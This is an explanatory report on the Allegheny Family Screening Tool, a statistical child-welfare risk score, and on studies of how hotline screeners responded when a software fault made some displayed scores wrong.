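# Call screener overrides of child-welfare risk scores in Allegheny County

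## What does a call screener decide, and what does the risk score add?

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a statistical model that the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used since August 2016. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, the model uses government records about the family to calculate a score from 1 to 20. The call screener, the hotline worker who handles the report, sees this score before the county decides whether to investigate. A high score means that children with similar records often ended up in foster care or, in the tool's first version, were often reported to the hotline again. Screeners have always been free to disagree with the tool and often have, which researchers call an override. Allegheny is an unusually good place to study overrides because a technical fault made some of the displayed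 scores wrong for a time.

A call screener decides whether to send a referral for investigation (screen it in) or close it without one (screen it out). A referral is one report to the hotline and may name several children. Investigators, not screeners, decide whether abuse took place, and a judge decides whether to remove a child from home. The screener's choice still matters, because an investigation intrudes on a family even when it finds nothing, and closing a referral can leave a child in danger.

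### Which reports leave a choice

Pennsylvania law divides reports into two classes and gives hotline staff discretion over only one. Reports of abuse or severe neglect are classed as "child protective services" (CPS). *Investigation of reports* (2023), in the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes, requires the county agency to begin investigating suspected child abuse immediately, and hotline staff have no say. CPS reports made up 17% of the county's total in 2015, according to the design report that opens the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

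The other class is "general protective services" (GPS), which consists mostly of neglect, such as a parent's drug use or a family's homelessness. These calls sometimes stem from poverty and do not necessarily indicate abuse (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2017). The county has discretion to investigate or dismiss them. Most referrals are GPS, accounting for 11,751 of the 15,768 the hotline received in 2017 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Frequently-Asked Questions*, 2019).

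In a field screen, staff check on the child in person before deciding whether to close a GPS referral or open a formal investigation. Before adopting the tool, the county required a field screen to close any GPS report involving a child aged six or younger. It then narrowed the rule to children aged three or younger, children in home or online schooling, and families on their fourth referral in two years without an investigation. Screeners may also ask for a field screen whenever they want to know more. From April 2010 to early May 2016, the county screened out 52% of its GPS referrals.

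### From the call to the decision

Suppose a teacher calls about two siblings who keep arriving at school hungry and in dirty clothes. The call may reach the county directly or through ChildLine, the state hotline. The screener writes down what the teacher saw and who is involved, usually the children, their parents, the person allegedly at fault and any other adults at the address. The screener then checks those names against official records and adds household members the caller left out.

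The screener then looks up the family's history in Client View, an application that draws on Allegheny's integrated data warehouse. It shows each person's past contact with child welfare, mental health, drug and alcohol, and homeless services, among others. Screeners had this access before the AFST existed, and the county required them to review whatever was relevant, but they lacked time and a common way of weighing what they found. A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process. One screener might change a decision because of a father's recent criminal record, while another might ignore the same fact.

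The screener then rates the referral for risk and for the severity of the safety threat, each from 1 to 3. Under the sequence set by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the screener clicks the button that produces the AFST score only after making these ratings. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, the two ethicists who reviewed the plan for the county, expected the score to appear a few hours after the call, once staff had identified the people involved. The screener therefore sees the score after hearing the caller's account, reading at least part of the file and recording a judgement.

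Sources differ on who makes the final decision. According to the department's 2019 answers, supervisors alone decide and screeners make recommendations, while the design report describes joint discretion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the main study of the faulty scores, describes the screener as the decision-maker, who needs a supervisor's approval only to close the highest-risk referrals. When a study reports what "screeners" did, the safest reading is that it means the decision screener and supervisor recorded between them.

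Staff must run the score before they finalise a decision, but they have not always done so in time. In late 2017, when they were short-staffed and receiving more calls than usual, they began sorting referrals by apparent seriousness before completing the normal review. A week or two later, some referrals in the "likely not serious" pile turned out to have high scores. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services admitted that it had no monitoring to catch this and was lucky to notice.

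After a referral is screened in, neither the investigator nor the courts see the score. If the investigation finds a need, the agency accepts the family for service, meaning it opens a case. Because the investigator doesn't see the score, a high score cannot directly influence the findings that researchers later use to judge the screening decision. It can still have an indirect effect by influencing which referrals are screened in, since only those are investigated.

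### How the first version produced a score

The first AFST ran from August 2016 to November 2018, and the study of the faulty scores examined this version. A team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan built it using 76,964 records from April 2010 to April 2014, each covering one child in one referral. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the end date as July 2014, probably because a trial rebuild in January 2017 used data up to that month. The rebuild brought no improvement, and the team planned to keep the original weights.

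For each child the team assembled more than 800 variables about everyone named in the referral. They covered earlier referrals and placements, jail bookings, juvenile probation, public benefits, mental health and addiction treatment, and the poverty rate of the neighbourhood. Many came in several time windows, such as the last 90 days or the last 548. The team kept 112 of them and left out race. (Whether other inputs stand in for race is a dispute of its own.)

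Two models then made two predictions. The placement model estimated the chance that a child would enter out-of-home placement within two years if the county investigated. The re-referral model estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not. Both were probit regressions, which later county papers loosely call logistic. In a probit model, each variable $x_j$ has a weight $w_j$, and the predicted probability is

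$$p = \Phi\Big(\alpha + \sum_j w_j x_j\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1.

The screener never saw these probabilities. The team ranked them and divided the ranking into 20 equal groups, so a placement score of 20 put a child in the highest-risk 5% and a score of 1 in the lowest-risk 5%. A score of 10 therefore shows where a child ranked, not a 50% chance of placement. In the historical data, 13% of children in screened-in referrals entered placement within two years, so most children with middling placement scores stayed at home.

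Since a referral can name several children and each child had two scores, the tool needed a rule for showing one number. It showed the highest. If child $i$ has placement score $P_i$ and re-referral score $R_i$, the displayed score was

$$S = \max_i \, \max(P_i, R_i).$$

A second rule set the mandatory flag, a label reading "mandatory screen-in", when any child's placement score was 18 or more, regardless of re-referral scores. The first row below shows an example with two siblings from *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019). The other two rows each change one number.

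| Older child: placement / re-referral | Younger child: placement / re-referral | Score on screen | Mandatory flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 15 | 7 / 11 | 15 | No |
| 12 / 19 | 7 / 11 | 19 | No |
| 12 / 15 | 18 / 11 | 18 | Yes |

The family in the second row gets a higher number than the family in the third and yet no flag, because its 19 predicts another phone call and the other family's 18 predicts a removal. The screener saw one number with no indication of which child or which model it came from. (A screener who knew the rules could work out that a 19 without a flag had to be a re-referral score.)

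The usual measure of the predictions' accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen child who later entered placement has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The team first reported an AUC of about 76% for the placement model that did not use race. It later found that children in the test data had siblings in the training data, which inflated the result, and the county's corrected figure is 70%. A model with that AUC ranks children better than chance but still puts many pairs in the wrong order.

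In the spring of 2017, about one referral in ten got no score because the county held nothing beyond basic demographic data on anyone involved.

### What the score leaves out

The first version of the risk score did not use the current allegation. It did use the number of victims named in the referral, their ages, and the type of source, such as the police, a relative or someone anonymous. In the example of the hungry siblings, the score would have been the same if the teacher had called about the same family on the same day with a much more alarming story, as long as it was still within GPS.

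The designers did this deliberately, borrowing the idea from hospitals, where a score for long-term readmission risk prompts a doctor to look beyond the crisis that brought the patient in. Screeners were already concentrating on the allegation, so the model was meant to add information about long-term risk. In training, the county told screeners that the score did not reflect the current allegations.

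The score also used only records that the screener could see. Dare and Gambrill thought the tool easier to justify if a diligent screener could in principle have found the same information by hand. On that view, the AFST adds a quick and consistent way to weigh the information in the file. The county had reason to want this. When the developers scored old referrals, they found that staff had investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, though only 1% of those investigated led to a placement within two years, and had screened out one in four of the highest-risk children. These figures use the model's own ranking to define risk, so they cannot by themselves show that the screeners were wrong. But it is hard to dismiss the finding that half of the highest-scoring children whose referrals staff screened in were in foster care within two years.

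### A mandatory flag that does not bind

The county set the flag's threshold to catch as many as possible of the children involved in deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment. In the historical data, the flag would have covered 24% of all referrals and 60 of the 123 referrals in the sample linked to such an event. The second figure is weaker evidence of prediction than it seems, because the sample includes children whose critical injury came before the referral or along with it. Only 18 referrals came more than 50 days before the event.

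Despite its name, the flag only makes investigation the default. Staff can close a flagged referral with a supervisor's approval, and the county documents and reviews these decisions. From December 2016 to November 2018, staff screened in 61% of flagged referrals and closed the rest, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. They also investigated 31% of referrals in the "low" category. A later county paper repeats an early study's finding that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the flags, but the department's data are the better guide because they cover two full years. The department says staff close so many flagged referrals because many of the children are teenagers with long histories in the system, whose current allegations do not feel like abuse or neglect to the person taking the call.

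### Later versions, and the tool in 2026

Version 2 replaced the first model at the end of 2018 and dropped the re-referral prediction. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that a high re-referral score could merely reflect a custody dispute in which the parties kept calling the hotline, and that it added nothing to the placement score when they compared both with hospital records of children's injuries. The displayed score became the highest placement score among the children. For the siblings in the first row of the table, it would be 12 instead of 15 if their placement scores stayed the same.

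The second version also dropped public benefits records and most of the behavioural health fields, because the incoming data no longer matched what the team had used to build the model. It added birth records and, at the screeners' request, the current allegation. The department had preferred to leave the allegation out, reasoning that screeners could assess it themselves, but agreed to include it because doing so raised staff confidence in the score. This matters when comparing studies, because a screener who set aside the first version's score over the allegation was using information the model lacked altogether, whereas the second version already had a coded form of the allegation and lacked only the detail of the caller's account. A different statistical method, LASSO, which automatically discards weak predictors, brought the AUC to 76%.

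Version 2 also replaced the flag with two protocols. A referral fell under the high-risk protocol if its score was above 17 and at least one child was under 16. The default was then to screen in, and a supervisor who disagreed had to give written reasons. The low-risk protocol covered referrals with scores below 11 where every child was at least 12, and its default was to screen out. The high-risk protocol applied to 24% of referrals and the low-risk one to 4%. The scale is built so that only 15% of child records score 18 to 20. The high-risk share of referrals must be larger partly because one high-scoring child is enough to put a whole referral under the protocol.

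The county has since extended the low-risk rule. By April 2024, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), it covered scores of 1 to 12 when all children were seven or older. The high-risk rule still applied to scores of 18 or more when the household had a child under 16, but screeners now saw the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, so they could no longer tell an 18 from a 20. The department says supervisors can override either default and "do so regularly". It also attributes scores from July 2019 through December 2020 to a Version 3 of the model, but does not explain how that version differs.

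The tool is still in use. As of late 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the AFST as something staff use alongside their own expertise. According to the page, the score estimates a child's likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years". The technical papers are more specific and define the outcome as a court-ordered removal. Removal is a stand-in for harm, and how closely it tracks harm matters a good deal.

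Other agencies have adopted similar hotline models. The 2024 county paper names Los Angeles County in California and Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado. Researchers ran randomised trials in Colorado. Oregon's child-welfare agency stopped using its own hotline algorithm in 2022. Most American agencies still rely on checklists that workers fill in by hand, and about two thirds of states use some version of one called Structured Decision Making.

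### When is a decision an override?

Closing a flagged referral goes against the county's default. Since Version 2, investigating a referral that falls under the low-risk protocol has also gone against a stated recommendation.

The tool makes no recommendation for the referrals in between. Vaithianathan and colleagues put 72% of referrals in this group and list "no policy recommendation" beside them. A screener who closes a referral with a score of 16, or sends an investigator for a score of 5, is therefore not going against an instruction. To count overrides in this range, a researcher first has to decide which scores amount to "screen in", and the count depends on that cutoff. It is the researcher who classifies these decisions as overrides, and the screener may not have thought of them as disagreements with the tool.

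There is some evidence that workers treat middling scores this way. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, but the transcripts showed no sign that they resisted algorithms on principle. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the related point that a screener can trust the score as a measure of long-term risk and still close the referral, for example because investigators visited the same family last month.

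Because of the fault in the early scores, we distinguish the shown score, which appeared on the screen, from the assessed score, which the model gives when someone later recalculates its inputs correctly. A corrective override is one made when the shown score was wrong.

In such cases, screeners could rely on the score too much or too little. Automation bias is following a computed recommendation despite available information that it is mistaken. At the hotline, this can be an omission error, in which staff close a referral because its score is wrongly low, or a commission error, in which they investigate because the score is wrongly high. Algorithm aversion is relying too little on a model, typically after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias comes largely from cockpits and medical diagnosis, where the task is to determine a fact, while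 algorithm aversion shows up mostly in forecasting. A screener wants to know both what is happening in a home now and what will happen there later, so it is hard to say in advance which problem to expect.

Whether a screener should ever depart from an accurate score depends on private information, meaning what the screener knows about a case that is missing from the model's inputs, especially what the caller said. Screeners who use this information well may achieve complementarity, where human and model together decide better than either would alone. To do so, they have to depart from the score when the information matters and follow it otherwise.

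## What went wrong with the scores, and what did screeners do?

The first version of the AFST calculated its score live. When a screener requested a score, the software looked up everyone named in the referral in the county's databases and fed the results into the two models. Some of those results were wrong, so screeners sometimes saw a score that did not match the family's records. The Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reports that the county confirmed the problem had lasted more than two years and said it had since fixed it. The first version ran for 28 months, so the fault probably lasted most of that time.

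Most of the detail comes from two papers by the same three researchers. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared how often screeners sent an investigator when the score was right and when it was wrong. Their 2022 paper, which has almost the same title but lists Riccardo Fogliato first, adds regressions and a full count of the wrong scores.

### How the inputs went wrong

The main cause was a set of live database queries that wrongly returned 0. The model's inputs include counts, such as the number of earlier referrals, and yes-or-no indicators, such as whether an adult has a recent jail booking. When a query failed this way, the model scored a family with a record as if it had none.

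In the probit formula, setting a variable to 0 removes its term, $w_j x_j$, from the sum. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a child's correct sum is −0.8, which means a 21% chance of placement, and that one indicator adds 0.4 to that sum. If the query misses the indicator, the sum drops to −1.2 and the chance to 12%. The child then ranks lower against past referrals and gets a lower score. The same fault could raise a score if the missing variable had a negative weight.

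The other cause was new information about the adults involved. As a case develops, staff may identify a different person as the alleged perpetrator. The assessed score was recalculated later, so it can reflect a role that nobody had recorded when the screener saw the shown score. In such a case, the shown score may have been correct given what the county knew that day. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect these mismatches to have moved the score less than the false zeros did. Still, the assessed score contains a little hindsight, so some of the differences counted below are not errors in the ordinary sense.

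The tool also showed newborns' scores as 0, a value that is not on the scale, for its first four months, until the county corrected the error at the end of November 2016. Because the screen displayed the highest score on the referral, the error would have mattered a great deal for a baby with no siblings, but not for one with an older sibling whose score was higher than the baby's correct score.

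Before launch, researchers tested the software by running the data warehouse's version of the model on old, anonymised records and comparing the results with scores from their own research environment, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. This test may well have missed a fault in the live queries because it used stored records. After launch, managers reviewed monthly quality reports, and the department added a way for workers to report a score that seemed wrong or surprising. But screeners saw only the final score and none of the inputs, so even if they suspected a score was wrong, they couldn't see that a jail record or an earlier referral was missing from the calculation.

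### How many scores were wrong

De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) sorted 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017 by whether the score shown was too low, right or too high, and by whether the mandatory flag appeared when it should have. The totals in this table are sums of their counts.

| Shown score | No flag due, none shown | Flag shown by mistake | Flag due but missing | Flag due and shown | Total |
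|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 3,820 | 1 | 1,682 | 333 | 5,836 (53%) |
| Right | 1,730 | 7 | 223 | 498 | 2,458 (22%) |
| Too high | 2,506 | 33 | 53 | 60 | 2,652 (24%) |
| Total | 8,056 | 41 | 1,958 | 891 | 10,946 |

Only about one in five referrals showed exactly the right score, and more than twice as many scores were too low as too high. One would expect this imbalance from queries that lost parts of a family's history.

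Most of the errors were small, however. When De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted shown scores against assessed scores, most referrals lay on or close to the line where the two are equal. In discussing referrals that merited a flag, the 2022 paper puts the share misestimated by more than five points at 10%. A screener who saw a 13 instead of a 15 still knew roughly where the family ranked.

Small errors in the score could remove a referral's "mandatory screen-in" flag, because the flag depended on a cutoff. When a placement score slipped from 18 to 17, the referral lost its flag and staff no longer needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Of the 2,849 referrals that merited a flag, 1,958 (69%) did not have one. Of all referrals, 26% merited a flag and 9% showed one. Only 41 of the 932 flags that screeners saw were wrong.

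In 223 referrals, the screen showed the correct score but the flag was missing. This could happen because the flag did not depend on re-referral scores. If a child's re-referral score was 19, the screen still showed 19 even after a false zero had pulled the placement score below 18.

### What the 2020 study compared

De-Arteaga and colleagues used referrals from before the tool's launch (January 2015 to July 2016) and after it (August 2016 to December 2017). To limit the data to cases in which a screener had a score to look at and a decision to make, they kept the 92.5% of referrals that had a score and removed the 19% that the law requires the county to investigate, such as reports of bodily injury or sexual abuse. They also removed 19% of the rest because the family already had an open investigation, which leaves the screener nothing to decide. That left 11,802 referrals with 27,575 child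 records, presumably all from after the launch, since screeners had no scores to look at before then.

The researchers wanted to compare decisions before and after the launch at each shown score. Neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault, however, so nobody knows what wrong scores the tool would have displayed in 2015. They used the assessed score for both periods instead. This is a reasonable substitute for one purpose, which is testing whether screeners ignored the tool. If they had, the relationship between their decisions and the assessed score should have stayed the same.

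They had both scores for the period after launch, so they could ask whether screeners treated referrals with wrong scores differently from referrals that looked the same on the screen but had correct scores.

### Screening before and after the launch

The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is because the agency investigates as many referrals as its resources allow, so the tool could change which families were investigated but not how many. Screeners did send investigators to more of the families with the highest assessed scores and to fewer of those with low and moderate ones.

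The clearest change was in the referrals that merited a flag. Staff screened in 58% of these before the launch, when no flag existed, and 71% afterwards. The monthly rate rose sharply in August 2016 and stayed higher. The researchers note that this is still well short of what they would expect if screeners had simply obeyed the tool.

The researchers attribute the rise to the tool because they saw no change at the time in county policy or in the types of calls. But the Allegheny County Department of Human Services changed its field-screen rule when it introduced the AFST, and the new rule added visits to families with repeated, uninvestigated referrals. These families would tend to have high scores, and a visit can turn up reasons to investigate, so some of the rise may be due to the new rule. The rule probably doesn't account for the whole rise, since it covered only some of the high-scoring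 families, but neither of the researchers' papers separates its effect from the tool's.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' 2022 paper does rule out some other explanations. If screeners had been drifting towards the model's view of risk anyway, their decisions in early 2016 should have followed the assessed score more closely than their decisions in 2015. The researchers compared the two periods, both from before the tool, and found similar screen-in rates across the whole range of scores. They also repeated the before-and-after comparison using only call workers who had handled at least 500 referrals in each period. The same shift appeared, so staff turnover cannot be the whole reason for it. (Neither check helps with the field-screen rule, which changed at the same moment as the tool arrived.)

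Later work is consistent with this. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* summarises research in which screeners' decisions followed predicted removal risk more closely after the tool was introduced than before.

The researchers offer two reasons why screening of the highest-risk referrals rose so much even though most of them never showed a flag. Most of these referrals still showed fairly high scores, which gave screeners more information than they had before August 2016. Working with the tool may also have led screeners to pay more attention to a family's history, including history they looked up themselves.

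### What screeners did when the score was wrong

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared referrals with similar shown scores and found that screeners' decisions differed greatly depending on whether the score was too low, right or too high. At shown scores of 11 to 15, screeners sent investigators in almost 60% of the referrals whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. If screeners had gone by the number alone, the two rates should have been the same.

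They found a similar pattern at the bottom of the scale. Screeners investigated about 30% of the referrals with the lowest shown scores, but only a very small share of those with the lowest assessed scores. They nearly always closed a referral when the score was low because the family's records contained little of concern, but often investigated when it was low because of a fault. Across the whole range, their decisions matched the assessed score, which they never saw, better than the shown score.

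The researchers then tested whether a lower shown score made an investigation less likely among referrals that merited a flag. The screen-in rate was about the same at every level. Even when the shown placement score was more than 12 points too low, enough to turn an 18 into a 5 or less, staff were as likely to investigate as when the flag appeared. If omission errors were common, one would most expect to find them among these referrals.

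There is less evidence about scores that were too high. At most levels of the shown score, screeners treated overestimated referrals much like correctly scored ones. They were less likely to investigate overestimated referrals only in the highest score group. Staff were also less likely to screen in referrals that displayed a flag by mistake. They screened in 57% of these, compared with 66% of all referrals that displayed a flag, correctly or not.

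That nine-point difference is weak evidence. The 2020 paper does not give the number of wrongly flagged referrals, but the 2022 paper reports only 41. With so few, nine percentage points is about four decisions, and the margin of error on the 57% would be about 15 points either way. The 57% should not be read as a success either, because supervisors and screeners still sent an investigator in more than half of the wrongly flagged cases, although some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons unrelated to the score.

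The 66% is lower than the 71% for all referrals that merited a flag, including the many that never showed one. Unless mistaken flags were far more common in the 2020 data than in the 2022 data, staff must have investigated referrals with a missing flag at least as often as referrals with a correct one. The "mandatory screen-in" label and the accompanying requirement for a supervisor's approval seem to have had little effect on screeners' decisions.

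The figures rule out that screeners followed the displayed score blindly, but they don't show that screeners recognized the errors. The fault did not affect referrals at random, so those whose scores were too low may have been more worrying in other ways. A screener could have responded to that without doubting the score.

### What investigators found

Screeners who often departed from the score could still have been wrong to do so. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore looked at how often the agency accepted a family for service after an investigation by staff who had not seen the score.

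Among investigated referrals with shown scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and 15% of the rest. Out of 100 referrals in that range whose score was too low, screeners would send about 60 for investigation, and the agency would open a case for at least 30. Out of 100 others in that range, screeners would send about 30 for investigation, and the agency would open a case for four or five. The share of investigations that led to a case was thus more than three times as high for referrals whose score was too low, when it should have been lower if screeners had been investigating them needlessly.

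Results for all investigations also improved a little after the launch:

| Result of a screened-in referral (2020 paper) | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted for service | 18% | 21% |
| Connected to an open case with the same family | 19% | 23% |
| Not accepted | 63% | 56% |

The researchers interpreted this as greater precision because a larger share of investigations reached families who then received services. That is plausible, but the agency decides which families to accept, and a caseworker who reads a long file may be more willing to open a case. The tool steered investigators towards families with long files, so the share of accepted cases could have risen somewhat even if the new investigations were no better chosen. The figures also cover only families whom staff investigated, so they do not show what investigators would have found in other homes.

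### Why the 2022 paper gives different rates

The two papers report different basic rates, even though they cover the same months and describe nearly the same exclusions.

| Rate, before → after launch | 2020 paper | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| All referrals screened in | about 45% → about 45% | 63% → 57% |
| Referrals meriting a flag screened in | 58% → 71% | 65% → 77% |
| Screened-in referrals accepted for service | 18% → 21% | 14% → 17% |

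De-Arteaga and colleagues' 2022 paper uses 12,680 referrals from before the launch and 10,946 from after it, and does not explain why these figures differ from the earlier ones. If the 11,802 referrals in the 2020 paper all date from after the launch, a 45% screen-in rate means about 5,300 investigations. The 2022 paper's post-launch sample is smaller but has over 6,200, so the researchers cannot have only removed referrals from the old sample. They must have changed how they counted referrals or what they counted as screening in.

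For this reason, subtracting a rate in one paper from a rate in the other does not give a valid comparison. Within each paper, the screen-in rate for referrals that merited a flag rose, by 13 percentage points in the 2020 data and by 12 in the 2022 data. The later paper also reports that the rate for all other referrals fell from 61% to 49%. Before the tool, staff were only slightly more likely to investigate a family with a score at the top of the model's range than any other family, but afterwards the difference was 28 percentage points.

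Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated their own study after county staff advised them to use different data and exclusions. This reduced the number of children in the period after launch from 51,750 to 35,697. In their first analysis, the screen-in rate rose by about ten points after the county adopted the tool, but in the second it hardly changed. They concluded that claims about the overall screen-in rate depend on which referrals researchers leave out. This is a good reason to trust comparisons between groups of referrals in the same dataset more than any single overall rate.

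### Other faults in the scores and the data

Besides the false zeros, the first version used mismatched benefits and behavioural health data, which the developers left out of Version 2. The county's systems had changed how they defined and grouped behavioural health diagnoses, and Vaithianathan and colleagues had no information that would let them convert between the old and new categories. An input could therefore match the database and still mean something different from what it had meant in the data used to train the model. Recalculating the score later would not obviously fix this, so even an assessed score may have been somewhat inaccurate.

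Duplicate records are a continuing problem. The county uses a program to match entries that belong to the same person, but it misses some. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that a score can therefore leave out information held under a person's second identification number. The false zeros had a similar effect.

The data that the county gave researchers had a related fault. In April 2022, county staff told Stapleton and colleagues that the identifier they had used to tell children apart contained errors. The staff supplied a new identifier that removed many of the duplicates, along with scores that the county had recalculated to correct for the original glitch.

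Recalculated scores are the right ones for judging the model, but they can mislead anyone counting overrides. The Associated Press reported that the same research group found workers disagreed with the tool's scores about a third of the time. The group used scores the county had later recalculated, not the ones screeners saw. Suppose a screener saw a 9 and closed the referral, and the recalculated score was 18. That decision would count as an override of the recalculated score, even though it was consistent with the score on the screen.

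## Does the glitch show that screeners noticed the errors?

After the launch, screeners' decisions followed the assessed score, which they never saw, more closely than the shown score. They may have spotted the wrong scores and corrected for them, but a screener can also decide well on a referral without noticing that its score is wrong. The screener may pay little attention to scores in general, or the caller may have said something alarming enough to determine the decision regardless of the score.

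According to Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, screeners were unaware of the fault, which lasted until February 2019, a couple of months into Version 2. (Chouldechova also co-wrote both papers on the faulty scores.) Screeners could therefore have noticed errors only in individual referrals, when a family's score looked odd. More than three quarters of scores were at least slightly off, yet the county took two and a half years to fix the problem, which is some evidence that even this was uncommon. However, many of the errors were too small to notice, and a surprising score could also be explained by the first version leaving out the allegation.

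### What the 2022 regression measures

To separate the effect of the errors from other influences, De-Arteaga and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 23,626 referrals from before and after the launch. If $p$ is the probability that staff screen in a referral, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 M + D(\beta_3 + \beta_4 S + \beta_5 M) + D(\beta_6 H + \beta_7 L + \beta_8 F + \beta_9 N) + \psi + \mu + \theta.$$

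Here $S$ is the assessed score, $M$ is 1 if the referral merited a mandatory flag, and $D$ is 1 if the referral came after the launch. The first bracket lets the launch change how closely decisions follow the score and the flag. The second bracket describes the glitch, where $H$ is 1 if the shown score was too high, $L$ if it was too low, $F$ if a flag appeared by mistake, and $N$ if a merited flag failed to appear. The last three terms are fixed effects, which are separate adjustments for each month of the year ($\psi$), each screener ($\mu$) and each type of allegation ($\theta$). They keep a lenient screener, or the extra calls from teachers during the school year, from distorting the comparison.

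A coefficient $\beta$ in this model is a change in the logarithm of the odds, so $e^\beta$ is an odds ratio. The coefficient for referrals whose score was too low is 0.530, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. If a correctly scored referral had a 50% chance of being investigated, an otherwise similar one with a score that was too low would have a 63% chance.

The researchers then fitted the same model to the 14,263 referrals that staff had screened in, to predict whether the agency accepted the family for service or reopened an earlier case.

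| After the launch | Screened in: coefficient | Odds ratio | Case opened or reopened: coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown score too low | 0.530 | 1.70 | 1.015 | 2.76 |
| Shown score too high | 0.174 | 1.19 | 0.203 | 1.23 |
| Flag shown by mistake | 0.721 | 2.06 | −1.445 | 0.24 |
| Flag due but missing | −0.220 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 1.13 |

The researchers count a result as significant only if its p-value is below 0.01. By that standard, neither estimate for mistaken flags is significant, and the only significant estimate for opened cases is the one for scores that were too low.

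### Scores that were too low

The model holds the assessed score fixed, so the coefficient of 0.530 compares referrals that should have shown the same score. For example, two referrals should both have shown 16, but one showed 16 and the other showed 12. Screeners investigated families like the second more often, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.5 to 1.9. If screeners had relied on the displayed score, they would have investigated those families less often.

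The agency also opened or reopened far more cases after these investigations. If it did so for 20% of the families with correct scores, an odds ratio of 2.76 would mean it did so for 41% of comparable families whose scores had been too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that screeners avoided omission errors and that the extra investigations were warranted. How much an opened case proves is a separate question, but this is good evidence that low scores did not lead screeners to close worrying referrals.

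The positive coefficient is weaker evidence that screeners noticed the numbers were wrong. A screener who recognised and corrected every error would treat a referral wrongly shown as 12 instead of 16 exactly like one correctly shown as 16. The coefficient would then be zero, so noticing alone cannot make it positive. The referrals with low scores must have differed from the others in some way that the assessed score does not measure.

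### Scores that were too high

Cheng and Chouldechova analysed 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018, a period that largely overlaps with the other study's. They held the shown score fixed instead of the assessed score, so they compared referrals for which screeners saw the same score. The table shows their estimates beside those from a linear version of De-Arteaga and colleagues' model, which gives effects in percentage points. The two studies use different controls, so only the signs and rough sizes of the estimates are comparable.

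| Change in the chance of a screen-in, in percentage points | Against correct scores showing the same number | Against correct scores with the same assessed score |
|---|---|---|
| Shown score too low | +12 | +9 |
| Shown score too high | −4 | +2 |

According to the bottom row, staff investigated referrals that should have shown a 10 but showed a 15 slightly less often than true 15s and slightly more often than true 10s. One would expect this if screeners gave some weight to the score and some to everything else they knew, so that part of the error affected their decisions. By the same reasoning, referrals in the top row, which should have shown a 15 but showed a 10, should fall between the true 10s and the true 15s, but staff investigated them more often than either.

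De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the small rise for scores that were too high as a possible sign of commission errors. But they found that the agency was no less likely to open a case for these families than for comparable ones, so the visits may have been justified. The rise was largest among referrals with low assessed scores, which the researchers acknowledge might reflect some automation bias.

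Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that scores that are too high may be harder to recognise, or that staff would rather make an unnecessary visit than miss a child in danger. They also cite laboratory evidence that people shift their predictions towards a machine's advice.

The way the fault worked would also have made wrongly raised scores hard to spot. A false zero raised a score when it replaced an entry that should have counted in the family's favour. To recognise that error, a screener would have needed to know which entries had negative weights, and the screen showed no weights. When a false zero lowered a score, by contrast, the file usually contained something plainly worrying that the model had not counted, such as a jail booking.

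### Flags that appeared by mistake

In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues took the lower screen-in rate for wrongly flagged referrals as a sign that staff were more willing to override a recommendation when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The 2022 regression instead compares wrongly flagged referrals with unflagged ones that had the same assessed score, which gives a better idea of what staff would have done without the flag. For a referral with both a mistaken flag and a score that was too high, the two coefficients add up to 0.895, or about 2.4 times the odds of an investigation. The p-value of 0.02 misses the researchers' threshold of 0.01. Among the wrongly flagged families that staff did investigate, the odds of an opened case were less than a third of those for comparable families. Commission errors would produce this pattern of more investigations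 and fewer opened cases.

This evidence comes from 41 referrals, and De-Arteaga and colleagues present it as a hint. But staff may have doubted mistaken flags more than correct ones and still investigated families they would otherwise have left alone. The lower rate in the 2020 result therefore doesn't show that they corrected for mistaken flags.

Missing flags also seem to have mattered. For a given assessed score and direction of error, the odds of an investigation were about a fifth lower when a merited flag failed to appear (coefficient −0.220). In 86% of these referrals the shown score was also too low, so the positive coefficient for low scores applies as well. The two coefficients add up to 0.31, which means staff still investigated these referrals more often than correctly scored ones. Even so, the flag probably influenced decisions more than the raw screen-in rates suggest.

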